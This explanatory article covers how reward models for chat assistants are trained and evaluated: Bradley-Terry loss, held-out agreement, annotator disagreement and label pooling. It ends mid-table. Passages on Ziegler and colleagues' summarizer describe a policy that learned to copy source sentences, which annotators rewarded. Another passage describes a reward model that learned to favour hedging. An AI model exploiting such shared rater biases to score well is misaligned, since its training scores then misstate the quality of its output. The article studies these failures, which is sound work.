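# Testing whether reward models rank text by quality, beyond held-out agreement with annotators

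## What a reward model is and what its held-out score measures

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, the reward, intended to measure how good the response is. Developers of chat assistants use reward models because nobody can write a formula for a good answer, and paying people to read every text a language model produces during training would cost far too much. Instead, developers pay people to judge a sample of texts, fit a reward model to those judgments, and use its scores for the rest.

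The usual check is to keep some human judgments out of training and count how often the reward model's scores agree with them. This held-out agreement is a sensible measure, but it is narrower than its common name, "accuracy", suggests.

### From preference pairs to rewards

Reward models are trained on preference pairs, each made up of two responses to the same prompt and a label for the better one. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) collected Reddit posts and several short summaries of each, some written by language models and some by the people who wrote the posts, and hired annotators to pick the better of two summaries. They released 64,832 such comparisons. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) widened the task from summaries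 to whatever customers typed into OpenAI's test interface. About 40 contractors ranked between four and nine responses at a time. Each ranking was split into pairs, so four responses gave six pairs and nine gave thirty-six. Most comparisons were labelled by only one contractor to limit costs.

Both teams built the reward model from a language model that had already learned to imitate human-written examples. They gave it a new final layer that outputs one number instead of a prediction of the next word. To train that number on choices between pairs, they needed a rule that connects rewards to choices, and the standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison:

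$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(r(A) - r(B)) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

Here r is the reward, and σ, the sigmoid function, squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal rewards give a probability of one half. Training then minimises the average, over all pairs, of

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma(r(y_w) - r(y_l))$$

where $y_w$ is the response that the annotator chose and $y_l$ the one that lost.

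In a Reddit post, a nervous young man says he is about to cycle to the beach on a first date. Summary A mentions the first date, the cycling and the nerves, while summary B mentions only a date at the beach. Suppose the reward model gives A 2.0 and B 0.5. The difference is 1.5, and σ(1.5) is about 0.82, so the model's predicted chance that an annotator picks A is about 82%. If the annotator picked A, the loss is −log 0.82, or about 0.20. If the annotator picked B, the loss is about 1.70, and training pushes the two rewards towards and eventually past each other.

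The formula uses only the difference between the two rewards. Rewards of 102.0 and 100.5 would give the same 82% and the same loss, so a reward of 2.0 means nothing by itself. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero point by shifting the scale so that the example answers their annotators wrote averaged 0.

The meaning of the 82% is less obvious, but it is usually read as the share of a population of annotators who would choose A. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) spells out this reading. Every response has one true, fixed utility. Each annotator adds a personal bias to each response's utility and picks the response with the higher total. Across annotators, the difference between the two biases follows a bell-shaped logistic distribution. This reading assumes that there is a single true scale for everybody and that disagreement is variation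 around it.

Once trained, the reward model has two main uses. In reinforcement learning, the policy (the language model under training) writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring responses become more probable. Stiennon and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the score:

$$R(x, y) = r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

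Here x is the prompt, y the response, π the policy and π₀ the model it started from. The penalty grows as the policy drifts from π₀, and it keeps the policy near the kinds of text the reward model was trained on. Best-of-N is simpler and changes no weights. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure: sample N responses to a prompt, compute the rewards $r_1, \dots, r_N$, and keep the response with the highest reward. Developers also use this procedure to filter training data.

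The reward models described so far are scalar, meaning they output only a number. A generative reward model is a language model that gives a verdict through the text it generates. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, divides these into models whose score is the probability they assign to a verdict token and models that write a critique. A judge prompt in *EnGRICH* (2026) is an example of the second kind. The judge must write its own answer to the user's prompt, compare two assistants' answers with it, and then end with one of a fixed set of labels, which include "slightly better" and a tie.

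Researchers compare scalar and generative reward models on the same test pairs, and which kind looks better depends on the pairs used. *RightDiff* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports results on two public sets, RewardBench and RM-Bench, the second of which also varies the style of the responses. ArmoRM, a scalar model with 8 billion parameters, scored higher on RewardBench (90.4% to 86.1%), but the paper's own generative model, of about the same size, scored higher on RM-Bench (76.1% to 67.7%).

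### What held-out agreement counts

For n preference pairs that stayed out of training, held-out agreement is

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\big[\, r(x_i, y_{w,i}) > r(x_i, y_{l,i}) \,\big]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Under this strict version, a tie on a pair with a labelled winner counts as a miss. Random guessing would score 50%.

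The held-out score does not measure the size of the gap between the two rewards. The table below gives five possible margins on a pair where the annotator chose A.

| r(A) − r(B) | Probability of A | Loss | Added to the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 0.818 | 0.201 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.502 | 0.688 | 1 |
| −0.01 | 0.498 | 0.698 | 0 |
| −5 | 0.007 | 5.007 | 0 |

In held-out accuracy, a margin of 0.01 counts the same as a margin of 5, although the first shows almost no preference. For example, on four held-out pairs, Model X could have margins of 5, 5, 5 and −0.01, and Model Y margins of 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 and −5. Both score 75%, but their average losses are 0.18 and 1.77. Model Y's loss is higher because its one error has a large margin and its correct rankings are near-ties.

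Small margins also make the agreement figure vary between runs. Interconnects' *A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench* reports three runs of one strong reward model on the same 985 pairs, in which only the batch size (the number of texts the hardware processes together) changed. Agreement was 76.4%, 77.1% and 77.6%. Before some repairs to the code, agreement for another model, whose average margin was close to zero, moved from 43.1% to 47.7% with the model and pairs unchanged. The case study concludes that an error of 1–3% is unavoidable on most results of this type, which is as large as many gaps between neighbouring models on a leaderboard.

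How much losing the margins matters depends on how the reward model is used. Best-of-N picks the response with the highest score, so any change to the rewards that preserves their order leaves the choice unchanged. Sun and colleagues build on this to argue that a reward model need only get the order right. In reinforcement learning, the spacing between rewards also affects training. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves this, and *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) found that judges with higher accuracy on fixed pairs often trained weaker policies.

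Some tests do take margins into account. One part of RewardBench 2 uses questions with several equally good answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A model's result depends partly on whether the gap between its scores for right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones. A model that scores "red" far above "green", and "green" barely above a wrong answer, would do badly on this part even if it ranked every right answer above every wrong one.

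### Three claims that rest on one figure

Razin and colleagues formally define accuracy by comparing the reward model's ordering with that of a "ground truth reward", the unobserved quantity the model is meant to capture. Nobody can compute that quantity, so in practice annotators' labels take its place. This substitution means that people can use a single percentage to support three different claims.

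The most modest claim is that the reward model predicts these annotators' pooled labels, meaning the single label each pair ends up with, however many people judged it. Held-out agreement measures this directly, provided there are enough pairs and they are cleanly separated from the training data. Ouyang and colleagues split their data by customer, so that no customer had prompts in both the training and test sets. With 985 pairs and agreement near 77%, random sampling of pairs alone gives a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points. Even this claim covers only prompts and responses like those in the test. Razin and colleagues warn that a policy in training produces its own responses, which may be quite different from those in a benchmark.

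A reward model's held-out score shows that it predicts what people in general prefer only if the annotators are representative of people in general. Ouyang and colleagues tested whether their reward models generalized to new annotators. They divided their annotators into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time, and tested on the fifth. The models agreed with annotators from the training groups 72.4% of the time and with the held-out group 69.6% of the time. This small drop is evidence that the models had learned more than individual quirks. But the held-out annotators had passed the same screening test, followed the same instructions and asked the same researchers questions in the same chat room, so the experiment only measures generalization to annotators selected and instructed in the same way. The annotators were mostly English speakers living in the United States or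 Southeast Asia, and the paper describes them as clearly unrepresentative of the people whom such models affect. They also agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, so "what people prefer" is less well defined than the phrase implies.

The most important claim for training is that the reward model ranks better text above worse. Agreement with held-out labels supports this claim only if annotators' preferences follow quality on the pairs in question. The labels cannot establish that, because they record only what annotators preferred.

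A reasonable argument for the premise is that annotators' mistakes should average out over many pairs if annotators are right more often than wrong, and more reliably so when the gap in quality is wide. Sun and colleagues formalize this as a proposition that, under that assumption, a model that agrees closely enough with the labels will also mostly agree with the true order. However, the bound starts from agreement above 85%, well over the InstructGPT figures. The assumption also excludes the case that worries people, where annotators tend to make the same kind of error on a whole class of pairs. Such errors do not average out. The reward model learns them, and this raises its held-out agreement because the held-out labels contain the same errors.

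Stiennon and colleagues report that in an earlier project on learning from human feedback, the annotators' judgments didn't match the quality the researchers wanted. The annotators rated the resulting summaries as good, but the researchers thought they were fairly poor. In a milder case, InstructGPT was asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, and it replied that nobody could accurately predict the result and listed the factors involved. Ouyang and colleagues had told annotators to reward humility about what one knows, and they suspect this is partly why the reward model learned to favor hedging. If they are right, a high reward for that answer correctly predicts the annotators' label but misjudges the quality of the text.

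Low agreement is just as hard to interpret. Sun and colleagues work out a case in which annotators of middling skill compare responses of similar quality and pick the better one only 67.5% of the time. A flawless reward model would then score 67.5% on average. A mediocre model could get the same score on cleaner labels, so the score alone doesn't show which model is better.

A reward model can rank text correctly by quality and still fail to predict which text most people prefer. For example, if most people prefer a flattering wrong answer to a blunt right one, a model that ranks by quality will score the right answer higher. So a test of quality needs some standard for "better" other than a poll of preferences.

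### What "better" can mean in a test

One way to get labeled pairs is to damage a sound text in a known way, so that the label follows from how the pair was made. Stiennon and colleagues reversed the roles of the people in summaries. Malik and colleagues had a language model alter a question slightly and then answer the altered version. For a prompt about the reasons for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945, one losing response is fluent but discusses the environmental effects of the bombings instead. Malik and colleagues checked the method by hand but not every item it produced, so an occasional pair may lack the intended flaw.

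Labels can also come from facts that someone can check. A short program can check whether a response obeys the instruction to answer without the letter u. A response that calls a triangle with angles of 27°, 73° and 80° obtuse is wrong, however well it reads, because the triangle is acute. But each check covers only one property, and a response can pass it and be worse in other ways. Malik and colleagues therefore read every example of the letter-u type to make sure that obeying the constraint had not spoiled the answer. Their labels for factual accuracy are less certain because they depend on the judgments of two language models. The models judged each response separately, and a response received a label only when both gave the same verdict.

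Much of what people want from text can't be computed, or cleanly removed to make a worse version, which leaves expert judgment as the source of quality labels. Stiennon and colleagues relied on it openly. They defined their task as producing summaries that were as good as possible "according to our judgments", stated a criterion (how faithfully the summary conveys the post to someone who reads only the summary), and trained their annotators to apply it. A stated criterion gives others more to dispute than a bare preference does, but the labels still depend on judgment. In one safety item, for example, RewardBench 2 labels a refusal as the better response to a request for a guide to building a homemade tattoo gun. That label follows from a rubric on when a model should comply, and many readers would have written the rubric differently.

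## How pooled labels hide disagreement among annotators

Annotators often disagree about which of two responses is better. When a dataset has several judgments of each pair, its developers usually combine them into one label before anyone trains or tests a reward model on the data. This step, called aggregation, discards the margin of the vote. A 3–2 split and a unanimous vote become the same label, so both count equally in held-out agreement.

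### From individual votes to one label

Suppose three of five annotators choose response A over response B. Under majority vote, the dataset lists A as the winner. Training then pushes A's reward above B's as hard as it would if all five had chosen A, and anyone who has only the pooled labels can't tell the two cases apart. Averaging scores also hides disagreement. In HelpSteer2, a public dataset from NVIDIA, each annotator scores each response's helpfulness from 1 to 5. Scores of 1, 3 and 5 have the same average as three scores of 3.

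Panels with an even number of members can also tie. If 60% of all annotators prefer A, a panel of four splits 2–2 about 35% of the time. Developers can drop these pairs, record a tie or toss a coin, and their choice changes the data. If they drop the ties, A wins 73% of the remaining labels, which overstates its support.

Some datasets also lose their most contested items before release. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that the original public version of HelpSteer2, with about 10,000 samples, left out samples with high disagreement. Stiennon and colleagues filtered their validation data similarly. Their annotators rated their confidence in each choice, and the team selected reward models using only labels above a confidence threshold.

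Filtering a test set this way is reasonable, because a pair whose label would change with different annotators is a poor test item. But the agreement figure then covers only the clearer part of the data. Filtering the training data is harder to defend. Stiennon and colleagues found that low-confidence labels helped their reward model less than confident ones did, but still improved it.

### How much the label depends on the panel

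Take a pair on which 60% of a large population of annotators prefer A, and draw three annotators at random. A wins if all three choose it or if exactly two do:

$$P(\text{A wins}) = 0.6^3 + 3 \times 0.6^2 \times 0.4 = 0.648$$

Suppose 60% of annotators prefer text A to text B, and the pooled label is the majority vote of three randomly chosen annotators. The label is then A about 65% of the time. Two separate panels of three give the same label with probability 0.648² + 0.352², or about 54%, only slightly above the 50% expected from coin tosses. Unanimity on a small panel is also weaker evidence of broad agreement than it looks. On this pair, 28% of panels are unanimous, and in 6% of all panels the three members all prefer B.

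| Annotators on the panel | Chance that A wins | Chance that two fresh panels agree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 52% |
| 3 | 65% | 54% |
| 5 | 68% | 57% |
| 101 | 98% | 96% |

Larger panels make the label more repeatable, but 40% of people still prefer B. A reward model that fits majority labels from panels of 101 annotators on many pairs like this one would learn to predict A with 98% probability. That is a good forecast of how the next panel would vote, but people usually read the Bradley-Terry probability as the share of annotators who would choose A, which is only 60% here.

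### The ceiling on agreement

A reward model has to score one response in a pair higher than the other (leaving exact ties aside), so it can't agree with everyone when annotators disagree. If a share $p_i$ of annotators prefers response A in pair i, the best possible agreement with individual annotators over n pairs is

$$\text{ceiling} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max(p_i,\, 1 - p_i)$$

On pairs that divide people 60 to 40, even the best possible reward model can agree with single annotators only 60% of the time, and with the pooled labels of three annotators only 65% of the time.

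Pooled labels can also make two different models look equally good. Suppose five annotators judge 100 pairs, agree unanimously on 60, and split 3–2 on the other 40. Model 1 agrees with the majority on all 60 unanimous pairs but only 20 of the split ones. Model 2 agrees with the majority on 40 of the unanimous pairs and all 40 of the split ones, so both models score 80 out of 100.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Perfect majority predictor |
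|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous pairs ranked with the majority (of 60) | 60 | 40 | 60 |
| 3–2 pairs ranked with the majority (of 40) | 20 | 40 | 40 |
| Agreement with majority labels | 80% | 80% | 100% |
| Agreement with individual votes | 80% | 64% | 84% |
| Agreement with majority labels after dropping the 3–2 pairs | 100% | 67% | 100% |

The annotators cast 500 individual votes. Model 1 matches 300 of them on the unanimous pairs, 60 on the split pairs where it sides with the majority of three, and 40 on the split pairs where it sides with the minority of two, for a total of 400, or 80%. Model 2 matches 200 on the unanimous pairs and 120 on the split pairs, for a total of 320, or 64%.

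Whether Model 1 is better depends on why the annotators split. If they disagreed on the 40 contested pairs because of taste, Model 2's perfect record on those pairs means little, and its 20 errors on pairs everyone found easy are serious. If the three annotators in the majority noticed a factual mistake that the other two missed, Model 2 has learned something useful that Model 1 has not.

The 84% ceiling in this example applies only to votes already collected, because a small panel's majority fits that panel's own votes better than it would fit new ones. If five annotators vote by tossing coins, on average 69% of their votes match the majority, but nobody could predict a sixth annotator's vote more than half the time.

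In a study of hate-speech classifiers, the average rate of agreement with annotators hid two very different rates. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, used 20,148 posts that three annotators each had labelled as hateful, offensive or normal. A classifier trained on the majority labels matched them on 69% of test posts. It matched 80% where the annotators had been unanimous and 58% on the other posts, which made up about half of the test set. Part of this drop is unavoidable because a new set of annotators would be less likely to reproduce a 2–1 label. The study did not test reward models.

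### What early agreement rates imply

For most preference data, the published figure is how often two annotators agree. This figure alone doesn't determine the ceiling, which is how often a perfect model could agree with a single annotator. If a share p of annotators prefer the more popular text in a pair, two annotators agree on that pair with probability p² + (1−p)². In the training data of Stiennon and colleagues, annotators agreed with each other 72% of the time. If annotators split in the same proportion on every comparison, this rate would imply p of about 0.83, so the ceiling would be 83%. If they all agreed on 44% of comparisons and split evenly on the rest, the agreement rate would still be 72%, but the ceiling would be 72%. Other mixtures give ceilings in between.

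The InstructGPT contractors agreed with each other at almost the same rate, 72.6%, which by the same arithmetic puts the ceiling somewhere between 73% and 84%. If the reward model was tested on similar pairs, its 72.4% agreement with its training annotators may have been close to that ceiling or more than ten points below it. A separate group of contractors, who had not taken the project's screening test, agreed with each other more often, 77.3% of the time.

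Agreement also depended heavily on which summaries were being compared. The researchers on the summarization project agreed about 65% of the time on their hardest comparisons, between two summaries from the same policy, and about 80% on the easiest. After they discussed a comparison, they agreed about 95% of the time. This suggests that some of their disagreement came from missing details or applying the criterion differently, although people also give way to each other in discussion. These rates come from projects in 2020 and 2022 whose researchers trained the annotators closely, so they should not serve as a norm for other datasets.

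### How often annotators diverge, and why

Zhang and colleagues obtained the individual judgments behind two datasets that were previously available only with pooled labels. MultiPref has about 10,000 preference pairs, each judged by four annotators, who could rate one response slightly or significantly better or declare a tie. HelpSteer2, with its contested items restored, has about 12,000 pairs and three to five annotators per pair. The team derived HelpSteer2 preferences from the helpfulness scores, counting a difference of one point as slight and two or more as significant.

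A pair counts as diverging if annotators disagreed about which response was better, unless everyone reported a tie or only a slight preference. Preferences diverged on 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. Strong disagreement was more common in HelpSteer2, where annotators significantly preferred opposite responses in 15% of pairs, compared with 11% in MultiPref.

The team also measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. They used a weighted version that penalizes disagreements by the square of the distance between the two answers. Agreement was low, with a weighted kappa of 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2.

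Zhang and colleagues argue that most of this disagreement reflects what individual people want from a response and shouldn't be treated as noise. The frequency of diverging pairs can't establish this. If one response in every pair were clearly better and each annotator accidentally picked the wrong one 10% of the time, then, ignoring ties, a panel of four would have at least one dissenter on 34% of pairs and a panel of three on 27%. These rates are close to those in the two datasets. The kappas do point to more disagreement, since they are lower than the 0.64 or so that this error rate would produce if each side won equally often. But weighted kappa also falls when annotators agree on the winner and differ about how much better it is.

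The stronger evidence comes from reading the pairs. The team developed a list of ten causes of disagreement from 100 diverging pairs in each dataset. Three members then coded 50 new pairs from each to check whether they applied the list consistently.

| Cause | What annotators disagreed about | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task underspecification | Which reading of a vague prompt to answer | 20% | 22% |
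| Verbosity | How much detail to give | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Lists, headings or paragraphs | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | Which piece of creative writing they liked | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | How much knowledge to assume | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | How to handle a risky request | 16% | 0% |
| Capabilities | Whether to claim inability | 4% | 4% |
| Comply or refuse | Whether to answer at all | 5% | 4% |
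| Refuse or refuse | Which of two refusals was better | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | False or broken content | 14% | 24% |

Disagreement over a pair can have several causes, so each column adds up to more than 160%. Verbosity is the most common cause in both datasets. For example, when asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, one model wrote 356 words of considerations and another wrote 53 words saying that it depends on the person. People could reasonably prefer either response.

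Annotators can also disagree because the task is underspecified, which is neither an error nor a matter of taste. For example, one prompt told the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One response described itself as a robust and scalable server, and the other printed a database command prompt. Annotators might well agree about this pair if they knew what the user wanted to do. A different mix of annotators would not supply that information, because it is missing from the prompt.

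Errors are also common enough to matter. In HelpSteer2, they contributed to about a quarter of the diverging pairs, and they are the only cause for which either the minority or the majority is plainly wrong. The estimate of a quarter is rough, since a share of 24% has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points either way on 100 pairs and about 12 on 50. The coders agreed moderately on the full set of causes, with a kappa of 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2.

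A bigger problem is that the responses don't show whether an annotator was careless. If a tired annotator clicks the wrong button on a pair where one response is longer, someone coding the pair later will see the difference in length and may attribute the disagreement to verbosity. Most pairs differ somewhat in length or format. To show that these differences cause disagreement, one would want to know how common they are among pairs on which annotators agreed, but the hand-coding covered only diverging pairs. Zhang and colleagues report that factors such as verbosity, complexity and vague prompts influenced over 75% of disagreements. This is good evidence that not all disagreement is noise, but it doesn't measure how much comes from differences in taste.

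Other researchers have tried to separate real disagreement from noise by using more information about the annotators. In *NUTMEG*, Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) simulated 150 annotators, 80% from one group and 20% from another, who labelled 500 items with five votes each. The two groups held opposite views on some items, and some annotators answered at random. As the number of divisive items rose, majority vote remained accurate for the larger group but became steadily less accurate for the smaller one. This is expected, because the smaller group has a majority in only about 6% of random five-person panels.

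Their statistical model takes each annotator's group as an input and estimates one label per group, along with each annotator's reliability. In the simulations it recovered most of both groups' views. Its reliability estimates correlated at 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for an older method that assumes one correct answer per item. Someone who relied on the older method could dismiss careful annotators as poor ones because their group disagrees with the majority. The simulated groups have no internal disagreement, though, which makes the problem easier than it would be with real people.

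Muhumuza and colleagues examined the words that annotators of the hate-speech posts had highlighted as reasons for their choices. When two annotators disagreed about whether a post was hateful or merely offensive, their highlights overlapped by more than half in 58% of cases, and some pairs had marked exactly the same words. In those cases, it is less likely that one of them misread the post and more likely that they disagreed about where hate begins. The researchers caution, however, that these two explanations can't be told apart with only three votes per post.

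Pooling labels usually removes the disagreement, whatever its source, before a reward model trains on them. Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models score one response above the other by about as much when annotators disagreed as when they agreed.

### When several responses are acceptable

A label that names one winner can also hide agreement, because annotators may think both responses are fine. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, studied this in Malaysia. One of their examples is the year of the country's independence. A reasonable person could accept either 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia.

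Chua and colleagues took 107 prompts on topics such as language, religion and work, with three model-written responses to each. For each prompt, three raters from a pool of 20 judged whether each response was acceptable, and they could accept any number. On 85 prompts (79%), at least two responses were each accepted by two or more raters. Picking a single winner would discard the other acceptable responses. The researchers interpret this as evidence that different responses are valid from different cultural or historical points of view.

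The 79% does not show this by itself. Raters accepted 625 of the 963 responses they judged, or 65%. Suppose that each rating were an independent draw with a 65% chance of approval, whoever the rater and whatever the response. The chance that a response wins at least two of three votes would be

$$q = 0.65^3 + 3 \times 0.65^2 \times 0.35 \approx 0.72$$

and the chance that at least two of the three responses do so would be

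$$q^3 + 3q^2(1-q) \approx 0.80$$

That is about 86 of the 107 prompts, and the study found 85. If a response needs all three votes, independent ratings would give two or more such responses on about 18% of prompts. The study found 21.5%, a difference of three or four prompts. Random approval without any points of view would therefore produce much the same figures.

Raters also wrote down their reasons, which are more informative. On a prompt about using Bahasa Melayu, the national language, in a private company, all three raters accepted practical advice about corporate life. Two of them also accepted a response about the tension between national identity and business communication. In all four of the paper's examples, the winning response had all three votes, so everyone who accepted the discarded response had also accepted the winner. The examples therefore show raters accepting more than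 one response, not dividing into opposing groups. Identifying such groups would require evidence that the same people, or people of similar background, accept the same kinds of response across many prompts, and 20 participants are too few for that.

The study does support the more modest point that ties can affect which response wins. On 44 of the 107 prompts, responses tied for the most votes, so a tie-breaking rule decided the winner. The response in position A won 57 prompts and the one in position B won 36, although raters accepted B responses more often overall (220 times against 212). The ties alone could account for A's lead, for example if the rule favoured whichever response came first.

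### Errors that annotators share

When annotators disagree, a developer can at least see that the label may be unreliable. If annotators all make the same mistake, their votes show no sign of it, and adding more annotators makes the label worse. Suppose each annotator has a 70% chance of preferring the worse response on some class of pairs, perhaps because it sounds more confident. A majority vote of three annotators then picks the worse response 78% of the time, and a majority vote of five picks it 84%.

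A likely example is *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), the earlier project whose annotators and researchers judged quality differently. The team trained a model to summarize Reddit posts and news articles, using a reward model based on 60,000 human labels. The summarizer learned to copy whole sentences from the source. For 1,024 texts of each type, three annotators compared its summary with one written by a person, and the majority preferred the summarizer's for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. The majority also preferred the source's first three sentences to the human summary for 97% of posts and 89% of articles.

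The annotators' preference for copied text was partly reasonable. Copied sentences are usually true to the source, and the researchers judged 26 of 30 of the model's Reddit summaries to be accurate, against 8 of 30 for a model that had learned from human-written summaries and paraphrased badly. The instructions told annotators to penalize inaccuracy and did not mention copying. But these reasons don't explain why annotators so strongly preferred copied text to summaries written by people. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some annotators used copying as a quick way to check accuracy. Majority votes could not correct the preference because most voters shared it.

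The researchers called it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same annotators whose labels trained it, because any habit those annotators share can raise the model's score. A new group hired and instructed the same way may well have the same habit.

Comparing pooled labels with a standard from outside the panel can reveal errors that annotators share. Ziegler and colleagues labelled some comparisons themselves, choosing the best of four texts, so random guessing would give 25% agreement. On Reddit summaries, the researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time and with the hired annotators 46% of the time. In the follow-up project, Stiennon and colleagues trained their annotators more closely and measured agreement on pairs. On one set of comparisons, annotators agreed with researchers 77% of the time and researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time, a difference within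 the margin of error.

Pooling three annotators' labels by taking the most common one raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, but the project usually collected only one label per comparison so that it could cover more comparisons. If annotators had disagreed with the researchers independently and with the same probability on every pair, three votes should have raised agreement to about 81%. The shortfall could come from mistakes the annotators shared, pairs on which people split evenly and extra votes don't help, or inconsistency in the researchers' own choices.

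## Scoring a reward model against all its annotators

When a dataset keeps every annotator's vote, researchers can compare a reward model with each vote as well as with the pooled label. The simplest measure is the share of all votes that the model matches. Reporting this share separately for unanimous and split pairs shows how the model's errors are distributed between them, although a small panel can be unanimous about a pair that a larger group would disagree about.

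### As good as another annotator

A match rate of 70% is hard to judge by itself, so developers often compare it with how often two annotators agree. Stiennon and colleagues did this for their summarization reward models. Both summaries in each pair came from the same policy, so a reward model couldn't score well just by favoring summaries from the better policy. The table shows how often a single annotator's choice matched each alternative.

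| Compared with | Summaries from a 1.3B supervised policy | Summaries from a 6.7B supervised policy | Summaries from a 6.7B policy trained on rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another annotator | 68.6% | 70.8% | 60.4% |
| Pooled vote of other annotators | 74.4% | 73.1% | 66.0% |
| 6.7B reward model | 70.8% | 69.7% | 62.3% |
| 1.3B reward model | 65.8% | 67.5% | 57.4% |
| Length alone | 54.4% | 56.9% | 55.8% |

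The larger reward model (6.7 billion parameters) predicted an annotator's choice about as well as a second annotator did. On summaries from the policy trained on rewards, both rates were about eight points lower than in the first column. Those pairs were probably harder, since annotators agreed less on them. But length predicted choices about as well as before, so the reward model's lead over length shrank from 16 points to 6.5. The 60.4% figure has a standard error of 5.9 points, which is too large to tell whether the reward model or a second annotator predicted choices better on these summaries.

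Matching a second annotator is also a lower standard than it sounds, because a reward model can usually agree with annotators more often than two annotators agree with each other. If 80% of annotators prefer the more popular response in every pair, a reward model that only equals a second annotator picks the less popular response in 20% of pairs. If all the pairs in the first column split people in the same proportion, the 6.7B reward model's 70.8% would mean it picked the less popular response in about 16% of them.

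The comparison also doesn't show what kind of mistakes the model makes. When a developer collects many votes, different annotators' mistakes partly cancel out. A reward model repeats its mistake on every text of the same type, and a policy in training can learn to produce that type. The two reward models agreed with each other on 78.8% of the pairs in the first column, more often than either agreed with an annotator. Both learned from the same labels, so some of this agreement may come from shared errors.

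Stiennon and colleagues also measured how often the reward models and annotators agreed with the researchers who had set the criterion for a good summary. On the first set of pairs, the researchers agreed with the larger reward model 78.0% of the time, with a single annotator 77.7%, and with the pooled vote of several annotators 84.4%. The larger reward model could therefore replace one annotator but probably not a panel, although the standard errors for the model and the panel are between three and four points.

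### Predicted probabilities and vote shares

A Bradley-Terry reward model also gives a probability for each pair, and researchers can check whether these probabilities are calibrated, meaning that its 70% predictions are correct 70% of the time. When annotators disagree, the result depends on whether the predictions are compared with individual choices or with majority votes. On pairs that divide people 60 to 40, a model that gives the popular response a 60% chance matches individual choices exactly, but it looks badly underconfident against the majority votes of large panels, which almost always favor that response.

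Comparing the probabilities with vote shares avoids this problem, but averages can still mislead. Suppose half of the pairs divide people 90 to 10 and the other half 50 to 50. A model that gives 70% on every pair is calibrated on average but doesn't distinguish the two halves. Detecting this requires comparing the probability with the vote share on each pair, which takes many votes per pair. On a pair that divides people 60 to 40, the share in a panel of five differs from 60% by 17 points on average, so even a perfect model would seem to be off by that much.

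A prediction of 60% for response A could mean that 60% of people would choose A, or that the model assigns a 60% chance to everyone choosing A. Zhang and colleagues looked at MultiPref pairs on which no annotator rejected the majority's choice. On these pairs, a Bradley-Terry model trained on every individual vote gave the response it scored higher an average probability of only 67%. Since there was no dissent to predict, most of the remaining 33 points probably reflects the model's uncertainty about which response people prefer.

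### Detecting contested pairs

Some developers would like to remove contested pairs from training or treat them differently, and for that they need a score that is higher on contested pairs than on clear ones. The usual measure of such a score is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen contested pair scores higher than a randomly chosen clear pair:

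$$\text{AUROC} = P(s_{\text{contested}} > s_{\text{clear}}) + \tfrac{1}{2} P(s_{\text{contested}} = s_{\text{clear}})$$

AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. For an ordinary reward model, the natural score is the gap between the two rewards, with a small gap suggesting that annotators disagree. For example, two contested pairs might have gaps of 0.3 and 2.0, and three clear pairs gaps of 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5. The contested pair has the smaller gap in four of the six comparisons between a contested pair and a clear one, so AUROC is 0.67.

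Zhang and colleagues trained separate reward models on MultiPref and HelpSteer2, starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open language model. They tested these models on 500 held-out pairs from each dataset, and also tested two larger public reward models, Skywork and Nemotron, on MultiPref. Accuracy in the table is agreement with individual annotators' votes. AUROC measures how well each model detects pairs on which annotators significantly preferred opposite responses.

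| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork (27B) | 0.651 | 0.494 | – | – |
| Nemotron (70B) | 0.638 | 0.400 | – | – |
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 0.663 | 0.458 | 0.683 | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, all votes | 0.648 | 0.438 | 0.678 | 0.489 |
| Mean and variance, older training loss | 0.533 | 0.549 | 0.574 | 0.573 |
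| Mean and variance, new training loss | 0.664 | 0.615 | 0.684 | 0.582 |
| Distribution over 1–5 scores | – | – | 0.659 | 0.648 |

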